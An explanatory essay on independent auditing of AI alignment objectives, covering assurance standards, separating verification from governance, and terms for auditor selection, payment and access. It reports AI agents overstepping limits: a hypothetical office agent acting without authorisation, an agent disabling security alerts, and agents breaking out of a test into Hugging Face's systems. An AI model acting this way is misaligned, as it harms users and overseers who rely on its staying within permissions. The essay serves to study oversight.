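# Independent auditing of whether AI alignment objectives have been achieved

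## What it means to audit whether alignment was achieved

In an alignment audit, someone independent of the developer examines whether an AI system behaves the way the developer said it would. For example, a developer might publish the aim that its software agents will stay within the permissions users give them. The auditor gathers evidence about what the agents do, compares it with the aim and publishes a conclusion. A hospital might read that conclusion before buying the system, or an insurer before pricing a policy, because neither can check the agents itself.

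Accountants have long audited company accounts. Auditing AI is newer, and people use the word "audit" for several quite different activities, so the term should be used carefully.

### Alignment objectives

An alignment objective is a stated aim about how an AI system should behave. The best-known developers publish long documents of these aims. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of it, ask that the company's Claude models be honest and not undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". When Anthropic announced the constitution, it conceded that the document is "no doubt flawed in many ways".

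OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should follow a "chain of command", a fixed order of whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes commitments by the company itself. OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (standing instructions from the operator) to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose.

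Claims about a model and claims about a company's intentions require different evidence. An auditor can learn something about whether Claude is honest by watching the model. But no number of test conversations would settle whether OpenAI optimises for revenue, because that depends on the company's intentions. OpenAI itself acknowledges that such commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour. To assess them, the auditor would need training records and interviews with staff.

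The developers also didn't write these documents mainly for auditors. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, notes that the constitution, an 84-page text published on 21 January 2026, names Claude as its primary audience and covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-purpose models. A word like "appropriate" can work in a text meant to shape a model's character, but it probably can't serve as a standard for outside auditors, since two honest auditors could disagree about which oversight mechanisms are appropriate.

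### Governance, verification, evaluation and audit

Governance means setting objectives, assigning responsibility, choosing safeguards and deciding on training and release. An auditor provides assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. The auditor may examine a developer's governance but does not take part in it.

The most useful source for the other terms is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from more than twenty organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, test developers' models, so they have a stake in how the field develops. A developer might state, "Before release we ran 500 permission tests, and the model failed four."

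Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Here the verifier would check that the 500 tests took place and that the model failed four of them. Evaluation means measuring or analysing some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluator could ignore the developer's statement and measure how often the model exceeds its permissions. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to mean either or both.

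An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. "Frontier AI auditing" covers only the most capable general-purpose systems, and requires the auditor to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

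Brundage and colleagues want an audit to include both verification and evaluation, because a developer that makes only trivial claims leaves the auditor little to verify. Their example of such a claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which could be true of a dangerous product. So the auditor also has to assess the system against a standard, such as a law, industry practice or the developer's own published policy.

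### The parts of an assurance engagement

ISAE 3000 is accountants' general standard for giving assurance about things other than past financial results. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues it, and national bodies adopt it. One national edition is the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). The standard's examples are sustainability reports, compliance with law and value for money, but its parts can be applied to AI with little difficulty.

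| Part | Meaning in the standard | In an audit of an AI agent's use of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the thing under examination | The developer |
| Practitioner | Whoever gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion | The auditor |
| Intended users | The people who will make decisions using the report | Customers, insurers, regulators |
| Subject matter | The phenomenon itself | How the agent behaves when its permissions are limited |
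| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | A rule for what counts as exceeding a permission, and how often is too often |
| Evidence | The information behind the conclusion | Test results, logs of real use, release records, interviews |
| Conclusion | A written statement of the outcome against the criteria | The agent met, or did not meet, the criteria |

Under the standard, the practitioner (here, the auditor) cannot also be the responsible party (the developer), an intended user of the report or the party that commissions the work. The developer may hire its own auditor. It may also be an intended user of the report, but ordinarily not the only one, so a consultant's private memo to the developer is a different kind of document, however thorough it is.

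The standard allows two arrangements for measuring the subject matter. In an attestation engagement, a party other than the auditor measures it, and the auditor concludes whether the result is materially wrong. A developer's published failure rate for its agent would suit an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter and reports the result. An AI audit could easily combine the two.

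AI audits run into the most trouble with their criteria. The standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations and requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Different criteria for the same subject can also give different answers, so the choice of criteria can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the evidence. In the standard's example, a firm might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved, or by how many customers bought again within three months.

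An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable, and cannot get them changed, must normally decline to treat the work as an assurance engagement. Under that rule, it is hard to see how anyone could formally conclude whether a model respects "appropriate" human oversight without more specific wording. However, if suitable criteria exist for one aspect of the subject, the standard allows the auditor to take on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. For example, one aspect of accepting oversight is that the model did not disable monitoring software when told to leave it running, and two auditors could reach the same judgment on that.

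AI audits will also rely on outside specialists. The IAASB (2026) has amended ISAE 3000 on the use of external experts, effective for assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

### Four questions

An auditor can ask four different things about an alignment objective:

1. Has the developer written the objective down?
2. Has it designed a control to secure the objective?
3. Did the control operate?
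4. Does the AI system in fact behave that way?

An audit can ask whether an alignment objective was written down, whether the controls for it were well designed, whether those controls operated as designed, and whether the objective was achieved. A control is a safeguard or procedure meant to keep the developer from missing the objective. Auditors distinguish a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people carried it out as written, from its operating effectiveness, which is whether people carried it out consistently over a period. Determining whether the objective was achieved requires outcome evidence, which is evidence about the system's behaviour itself.

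Answering the first three questions does not answer the fourth. Suppose a developer sells an agent that does office work on customers' computers. The developer states in its published specification that the agent will not act beyond what the user has authorised, and tells customers to expect breaches in fewer than 1 session in 100. Before each release, staff give the agent 500 tasks that each contain an explicit prohibition, such as a folder it must not open. A committee blocks any version that breaks the prohibition in more than five tasks. The records show that staff ran the full set of tests on all twelve of last year's candidate versions, that the committee received the results every time, and that it blocked two versions.

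The objective is in writing, the control looks sensible and people carried it out. The auditor then draws 2,000 sessions from real use and finds 60 in which the agent did something nobody had authorised. That is 3%, three times the stated limit. In nearly all of the 60, the user had worded an instruction loosely and the agent had interpreted it too broadly. The release tests missed this problem because they contained only explicit prohibitions.

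The developer and its numbers are invented, but the failure is real. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and disabled security alerts.

In hindsight, the second answer was wrong, because a control that lets so many breaches through is badly designed. But it took the live sessions to expose this, because an auditor judging the design has only a description of the control and the current knowledge of how agents fail, and on paper a committee with test results and the power to block a release looks sound.

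Conversely, a model may behave well even though its developer wrote nothing down and controlled nothing. The answer to the fourth question is then yes for now, but a customer has little reason to expect the next version to behave as well. This is why the first three questions are worth an auditor's time even though none of them is about behaviour.

Readers of an audit report need to know which question its conclusion answers. One of ISAE 3000's sample statements is that a company's internal control "operated effectively" against named criteria during a period. This answers the third question, but readers can easily mistake it for an answer to the fourth when it appears under the words "independent assurance report".

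### A bounded claim

Nobody can watch a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same post and says it therefore relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in more constrained settings. It describes how well these carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

Accountants face a version of the same limit. ISAE 3000 treats even its higher grade, "reasonable assurance", as less than absolute, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". The AI case seems harder, though. A sample of a company's invoices for last year is informative about the rest because the set is finite and no longer growing, but auditors have no such set to sample from for the situations an AI agent will meet next month.

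Brundage and colleagues describe how an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about a developer as a whole. A developer runs many models at once, including internal research versions and variants for particular customers, and an auditor may have examined the best-behaved of them. The audited system also changes. Even when the model stays the same, a new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can change its behavior. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as expired when those conditions are no longer met. They would also grade each audit on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, by how much confidence it can support.

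An audit can support only a claim limited to the version, access and period it examined. For the office agent, it might conclude that the audited version, with access to email and files, acted without authority in 3% of the sessions sampled between March and June. The kinds of evidence described here could not support a certificate that the agent "is aligned", because that claim has no such limits.

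### Evaluations under the name of audits

Much of what people now call AI auditing is evaluation. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) used the word broadly, listing five kinds of audit: tests of AI systems, and reviews of training design, deployment, security and governance. OpenAI uses it more narrowly, for automated "auditor agents" that search for ways to make its own models misbehave. Both uses are reasonable, but a behavioural test or an internal search for failures can be done without agreeing on criteria beforehand or reaching a formal conclusion.

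If an evaluator reports that a model exceeded its permissions in 3% of test tasks, nobody can call that a pass or a fail without a criterion for how much is too much. In accounting, a practitioner on an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides which steps to take and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. Much outside testing of AI models looks closer to agreed-upon procedures, since it takes place under private contracts and, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication.

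Such testing is still useful. Brundage and colleagues point to government institutes in Britain and the United States whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. The danger is that readers may infer too much from the label. Apollo Research itself listed false confidence as a limit of auditing, and also noted that behavioural tests provide no guarantees.

Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense "does not yet exist", though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. They also found that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that assessments focused on models, with comparatively little attention to safeguards or how developers make decisions. Outsiders therefore had part of an answer to the fourth question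 and very little on the second and third.

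## Why verification is kept separate from governance

In the office-agent example, one company stated the objective, wrote the 500 release tests, set the limit of five failures and decided which versions to ship. Nothing suggested that its staff were dishonest, but their tests missed a kind of breach that an auditor found as soon as they sampled real sessions.

An outside check is needed partly because developers have conflicts of interest, which is the reason people usually give, and partly because a developer's own check can fail even when nobody wants a particular answer.

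### The argument for separation

The people who govern an AI system have a stake in finding that it meets its objectives. Suppose that a week before its release date, the next version of the system breaks a prohibition in six of 500 test tasks, one more than the limit. Someone looks at the sixth failure and asks whether the task was badly worded. It may have been, but if the person asking also set the limit and promised the date, they have a motive to conclude that it was, and they probably won't look as hard for badly worded tasks among the 494 that the system passed.

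People also tend to test for the failures they already have in mind. The staff who wrote the release tests pictured an agent breaking an explicit prohibition. If the same staff then judge whether the tests were adequate, they will be looking for that same failure.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that people had assumed models that only produce text couldn't carry out projects with many steps. Then, in early 2023, AutoGPT and similar programs combined several instances of a language model to pursue such projects. According to the paper, no internal audit that considered only the model's current uses had foreseen or tested for this.

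The AutoGPT example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show that any outside auditor foresaw AutoGPT either. An outside auditor who runs the developer's list of tests will miss the same problems the developer missed. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has picked.

Finally, even if a developer's staff overcame both problems, a customer couldn't know that they had. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) requires anyone giving assurance to have both independence of mind and independence in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion without compromising influences. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable, informed outsider to doubt that ability. A scrupulous developer that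 checks itself may have independence of mind but can't have independence in appearance, so it too has something to gain from an outside audit.

### The self-review threat

IESBA's code of ethics lists five threats to an accountant's judgment. Four come from interests, loyalties or pressure, such as owning shares in the client or having worked with its managers for years. The fifth, the self-review threat, can arise without any of these. It is the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier judgments or work, their own or a colleague's, when they rely on them in their current work.

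The code therefore bars a firm from taking on management responsibility for anything on which it gives assurance. IESBA's examples of management responsibilities include setting policies, authorising transactions, deciding which recommendations to carry out, and taking responsibility for designing or monitoring internal controls. Holding the only complete set of the client's relevant records also counts, so an auditor shouldn't maintain monitoring logs for the developer.

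IESBA wrote these rules for accountants, and they don't bind most of the people who test AI models. But they carry over to the office agent quite directly. An auditor who will report on whether the agent stays within its permissions may not:

- design the control, for example by writing the release tests the developer relies on;
- choose the threshold, meaning the number of failures at which the committee blocks a version;
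- take the release decision, or hold a vote on the committee that takes it.

An auditor has to decide what counts as a pass. The auditor might judge the agent against the developer's public figure of 1 session in 100, or against a stricter industry norm, and defend that choice in the report. The developer's limit of five failures in 500 tasks is different because it determines which versions ship. If the auditor sets that limit, and versions just under it misbehave in real use, next year's audit has to cover whether the auditor's limit was a mistake.

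An auditor can still give advice. If it finds that the agent misreads loosely worded instructions, it can recommend including some in the release tests. IESBA allows this only if the client's management makes the decisions. The developer has to put a suitably skilled person in charge, judge for itself whether the auditor's work is adequate and accept responsibility for what it does next. If the auditor wrote the new test tasks and the developer adopted them without assessing them itself, the auditor would have designed the control.

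The rules for audits of financial statements are stricter. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021) bans audit firms from providing "public interest entities", such as listed companies, with any non-audit service that might create a self-review threat. The board decided that no safeguard can reduce the threat to an acceptable level for these clients. With other clients, a firm can sometimes manage the threat by giving the work to staff outside the audit team or by adding a reviewer who had no part in it. With either kind of client, the firm may still advise on matters that come up during the audit itself.

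The 2021 ban doesn't cover audits of how an AI system behaves, so whoever writes the rules for those will have to choose how strict to be. The stricter approach seems right for the largest developers, because so many people rely on their claims. But few people can test the most capable models well, and a developer would want those same people to help it build better safeguards. Under a strict rule, an organisation could take on only one of these roles with each client.

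### The Three Lines Model

IESBA's rules apply to the outside auditor. Companies commonly divide responsibilities internally using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), announced in July 2020 as an update of its "Three Lines of Defense". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that most listed companies have adopted the model and that it is especially popular in finance.

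The "lines" are kinds of work on risk, all of them overseen by a governing body, which is usually the board. At the developer of the office agent, they might look like this:

| Role in the model | Who fills it at an AI developer | Part in the office-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| First line: deliver the product and manage its risks | Research, engineering and product teams, including safety staff who train the agent or build its safeguards | Build the agent and run the 500 tests |
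| Second line: expertise, monitoring and challenge | The risk function, and safety staff who scrutinise the builders' work | Ask whether tests of explicit prohibitions are enough |
| Third line: independent assurance and advice to the board | Internal audit | Check whether the tests and the committee worked as described |
| External assurance | The outside auditor | Sample 2,000 live sessions and report to people outside the company |
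| Governing body | The board | Receive the reports and hold managers to account |

The safety team is the hardest to place. The IIA intends the lines to distinguish roles rather than departments, and accepts that one team, or even one person, may have roles in both the first and second lines. For example, a researcher might train the agent to ask before acting, which is first-line work, and then review a colleague's release tests, which is second-line work.

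A developer may want to protect its safety team by having the team's head report directly to the board, but this does not make the team an independent auditor. The Institute of Internal Auditors has no objection to the arrangement, but holds that second-line roles such as this are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because their work is part of how managers reach decisions. A safety team that can veto releases is even further from being an auditor. The veto may well make the product safer, but it also means that an audit of release decisions is partly an audit of the safety team.

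Internal audit gets its independence from its relationship with the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, who runs the function. It also approves the audit plan and resources, and can meet the executive without managers present. Internal auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on any activity for which they are, or recently were, responsible. If the chief audit executive has been running part of the compliance programme, the board has to bring in a qualified third party to examine that part. This precaution is much like IESBA's rule on self-review, but it applies to employees.

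### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett argues that AI developers should have an internal audit function in this technical sense, which he distinguishes from any audit that is simply done in-house. Internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture than managers do, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The studies he cites associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. But those studies don't cover AI developers, and the association may exist because well-run firms are more likely to pay for good auditors.

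*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. It proposes a chief audit executive who would report to the board and submit an audit plan, based on the developer's largest risks, for the board's approval.

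Audits could cover three levels. Model-level audits examine the model's behaviour and abilities, and whether the developer's own tests measure them properly. System-level audits examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they use, and whether the board's oversight works. Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan sets aside 100 days for the developer's tests of dangerous cyber capabilities, another 100 for the filters that block harmful outputs, and 80 for incident response.

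Auditing governance is cheapest, and the findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models. But auditors are also most easily fooled at this level. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers used them. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of what it can do, but the findings go out of date fastest, and the work needs scarce specialists. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels.

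They favour "co-sourcing", in which an internal chief audit executive keeps control of the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Internal employees can then handle the most sensitive material. A developer could also recruit auditors from its own safety teams, but they would need a cooling-off period before examining controls they had helped to design.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers some reason to set up such a function. Its signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, and the results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify who does the assessing.

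Internal auditors can read material that a developer might never send to another organisation, and they can check a year later whether managers fixed the problems they found. An outside auditor could make good use of their work. But internal auditors report to managers and the board, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the office agent wouldn't normally see their reports. If the developer published a favourable report, the hospital couldn't tell whether the developer had withheld unfavourable ones.

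Internal auditors are also employees. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may doubt a company can audit itself impartially, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture the audit function. Manheim and colleagues argue more harshly that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", a show of safety without the substance. A reporting line to the board reduces the risk of capture by managers, but it helps less when the board wants the release as much as the managers do.

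METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk shows how hard it is for a reviewer to have both independence and access. METR was independent, but according to Gomez and colleagues, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than directly inspecting the underlying sensitive evidence, which Anthropic's staff could access.

### The case against separation

Many scholars regard auditing as an instrument of governance, so it sounds odd to insist on separating the two. Mökander and co-authors propose auditing language models at three layers, one of which is the governance of the company that provides the model. Schuett notes that Raji and co-authors (2020) use "internal audit" for audits by members of the organisation being audited. Manheim and colleagues describe Raji and co-authors' approach as a multi-stage process that serves partly to produce documents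 that give outsiders some insight.

These scholars are right if "governance" means everything that keeps an organisation answerable. Under the IIA's first principle, assurance is part of governance, alongside accountability and action. The separation defended here is only between verification and governance in the narrow sense, which is deciding on objectives, safeguards and release, so most of the disagreement is about what the word means. The wider usage is still a useful reminder that an audit achieves little unless somebody with authority over the system acts on it.

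A more serious objection is that outsiders know less than insiders. Gomez and colleagues accept that external teams lack deep knowledge of a developer's technology and safety culture, which makes it harder for them to tell whether a control works in practice or only on paper. A newly arrived auditor doesn't have the sense of where to look that an engineer gains from watching the office agent misbehave for a year.

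Keeping verification separate from governance divides roles and decisions but still allows the two sides to share information. The IIA says that "independence does not imply isolation" and expects internal auditors to have unfettered access to people, resources and data. An outside auditor could likewise read the logs, interview the engineer and ask her to suggest tests, but she wouldn't decide which tests to run or what the report concludes. Developers can share sensitive material on these terms. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models to look for signs of scheming.

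This reply works in principle, but separation allows more access than outside auditors usually get. Internal auditors have a board to insist on their access, while an outside auditor gets only what the contract provides. Even under a good contract, some knowledge doesn't transfer through files and interviews. Separation therefore probably means that auditors miss some problems an insider would have caught, so developers have good reason to keep testing their own systems thoroughly and not treat the audit as a substitute.

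The last objection is that managers may come to treat safety as someone else's job. Critics of the three lines have made a similar complaint for years. Advisense's *New Perspective On The Three Lines of Defense* (2020), a consultancy's summary of the debate, reports that the model tends to create organisational silos, and that scandals occurred at organisations that had all three lines clearly in place. The summary shows that having the lines doesn't guarantee that an organisation will avoid scandal, but it can't show that they made matters worse, because it doesn't compare these organisations with ones that lacked them.

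Separating verification from governance doesn't formally change who is responsible. The IIA holds that people in first-line roles remain responsible for managing risk even where a law requires others to oversee them, and IESBA requires the client's management to accept responsibility for acting on an auditor's advice. But a rule can't make a busy product manager feel responsible. Naming people might help. In Gomez and colleagues' sample audit finding, an investigator can't reconstruct an incident because the system has already deleted the conversation logs. The entry includes management's response and the owner of the fix.

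Managers who work alongside a large safety team every day can easily assume that it has the risks covered. They seem less likely to assume this of an auditor who arrives later, takes no part in the work and may publish a finding that the managers failed.

### Telling an audit from advice

It is more useful to ask how a piece of work was arranged than what its title is. Three questions are usually enough.

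1. **Who chose the question?** An auditor may agree the subject with the developer, but then decides what to test and how. An adviser answers the question the client asks.
2. **Who may change the system?** An auditor can recommend a change, but the developer has to decide on it. Someone who can alter the agent, its safeguards or the release threshold is helping to govern it.
3. **Who receives the conclusion?** An audit is for people who rely on the developer's claims. Advice is for the managers who asked for it.

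Suppose four different groups examine the same 2,000 sessions of the office agent, and all of them find the same 60 breaches.

| Who examines the sessions | Who chose the question | Who may change the agent | Who receives the conclusion | What the work is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team | The team and its managers | The team, with the engineers | Managers | Governance |
| A consultant | Managers | Managers, with the consultant's help | Managers | Advice |
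| Internal audit | Internal auditors, under a plan the board approved | Managers | The board and managers | An audit for the board, but not for customers |
| An outside auditor | The auditor, within an agreed subject | Managers | Customers, insurers and regulators, as well as the board | An audit outsiders can use |

The last row can apply even if outsiders don't see everything. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version.

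Real arrangements often separate verification from governance only in part. An outside firm might choose its own tests and leave the agent alone, but send its findings only to the managers who hired it. Even if the work were excellent and led the developer to fix all 60 breaches, the hospital would not see the findings.

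## Appointing the auditor: payment, access and the right to publish

An outside auditor can examine a developer only on terms the developer accepts, and public debate about those terms began in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer for a time with access to its systems and staff. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day that his company would also use embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that listed independent evaluation among its safety measures. According to Reuters, the one-page accord did not specify how evaluators should work.

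That left most of the substance to private contracts. Each contract has to settle who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and whom they may question, and who controls the report. If any of these terms is weak, the auditor can't reach some conclusions, however good the testing is.

### Who selects the auditor

At present, the developer chooses the auditor. Experts told Reuters that this worries them, and it should worry readers of audit reports even if every candidate is honest. Auditors differ in what they test and how strictly they read a criterion, so a developer that knows their habits can pick the one most likely to report favourably. A customer who reads that report can't conclude that another competent auditor would have agreed.

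In September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. The obvious objection is that Accenture also does business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, and they plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Faculty would therefore be criticising a product its parent company helps to sell if it reported that Claude ignored its permissions.

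This is awkward under Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which include having no stake in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les*. Accenture is so large that it could reasonably answer that it doesn't depend on any single supplier. But accountants' ethics rules also require independence in appearance, and a reasonable outsider who knew about the partnership would probably have doubts. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Publishing the value of the commercial relationship would help outsiders judge the conflict, though it wouldn't remove it.

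### Who pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment on this system. About half of the 473 plants in the study carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

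- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent a separate team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings (a "back-check");
- in the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine soot and dust in chimney smoke. The researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The legal limits had not changed, so managers probably cut emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate readings.

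It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI. The researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from central payment and how much from auditors knowing that someone might repeat their readings. Gujarat also had a regulator with legal limits to enforce and many auditors doing similar work. Random assignment makes less sense when only a handful of organisations can test the most capable models and each has different strengths. There is also no central pool to pay for AI audits, and the White House accord did not create one.

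The incentive probably carries over, and it may be harder to detect, because an auditor of the office agent can act on it without noticing, just by reading loosely worded instructions generously. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to favor a plant had to write down a false number.

Back-checks would be fairly easy to copy. The auditor of the office agent found 60 breaches in 2,000 sessions and classed the other 1,940 as clean. A second auditor could draw 200 of the clean sessions at random and classify them again. If four were breaches, the first auditor probably missed about 39 in all, and the breach rate would be closer to 5% than 3%.

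Some evaluators avoid the problem by charging no fee. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November and agreed to pay two of them, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The other two, METR and Transluce, take no fee but may accept computing or API credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

Refusing a fee removes one source of influence, but an evaluator still depends on the developer to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions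 at OpenAI's request, apart from redactions of non-public information. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

Either kind of dependence most weakens the credibility of favorable findings. If METR reports a serious failure at a company whose cooperation it needs, readers have little reason to suspect bias, but they have more reason to question a report that it found no serious failure.

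### What the auditor may see

Early outside testing relied on informal cooperation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces a passage in which METR once described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

One difficulty in negotiating such commitments is that "access" can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a paper from January 2026, divides it into access to the model, information about the model and time to work. It then proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These grade what an evaluator receives, unlike the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence an audit supports. For the office agent, the levels might work out like this:

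| Access level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could find out | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access (inputs and outputs only) and minimal information | That the agent breaks certain prohibitions in the auditor's own tests | Whether training encouraged the breaches, or whether the developer already knew |
| AL2 | Grey-box access (some of the model's inner workings) and substantial information | Whether the developer's release tests covered loosely worded instructions | Whether the agent's written reasoning matches what happens inside the model |
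| AL3 | White-box access (full inner workings) and comprehensive information | Whether training rewarded overreach, and whether the model carries internal signs of it | How the agent behaves for customers, unless the auditor also gets records of real use |

Even with excellent access to a model, auditors can't answer every question about its behaviour. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has a gap of this kind. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company laptops, office space and internal tools "on a par" with those of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the model's architecture (its internal design).

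The auditor found the 3% breach rate by reading real sessions with the office agent, but those sessions are customer data, which there are good reasons to protect. METR could still study how Anthropic's own staff use Claude, or Anthropic could supply sessions with personal details removed. Without access of this kind, METR couldn't independently estimate how often Claude oversteps for customers.

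Withholding architecture details from auditors also matters, because some designs may leave monitors less readable reasoning to check. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the issue warrants it. Without them, an auditor can test whether monitoring works today but has less basis for saying whether it will work on the next design.

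Too little time can limit an audit as much as restricted access to data. OpenAI first planned the Hugging Face investigation as a two-day visit, but it took six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on records they had reason to think were incomplete.

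### Whom the auditor may question

An engineer can tell an auditor which log to open, or mention that the release committee once met by email and skipped the discussion. An auditor who can't have such conversations may still measure the agent's behaviour, but will struggle to conclude that a control operated as described, and can't say with much confidence that nothing relevant was missing from the files.

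METR's staff at Anthropic can talk to employees fairly freely. OpenAI's November terms are tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's researchers may speak only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo may suggest names. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of reporting by the broadcaster NPR, assessors can ask to speak to someone not on the list, but must involve OpenAI's management first. This would presumably deter an employee who wanted to criticise that management.

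Apollo has also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because it keeps office gossip out of the findings, and the right to disclose a refusal is a real protection. But if a manager told staff in a meeting to ignore a failed test, and there was no written record, Apollo would have trouble reporting it without OpenAI's confirmation.

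The dispute over OpenAI's firing of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026 has made these conversations more delicate. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI says it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The company suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had helped METR with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to chat with the researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not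 approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

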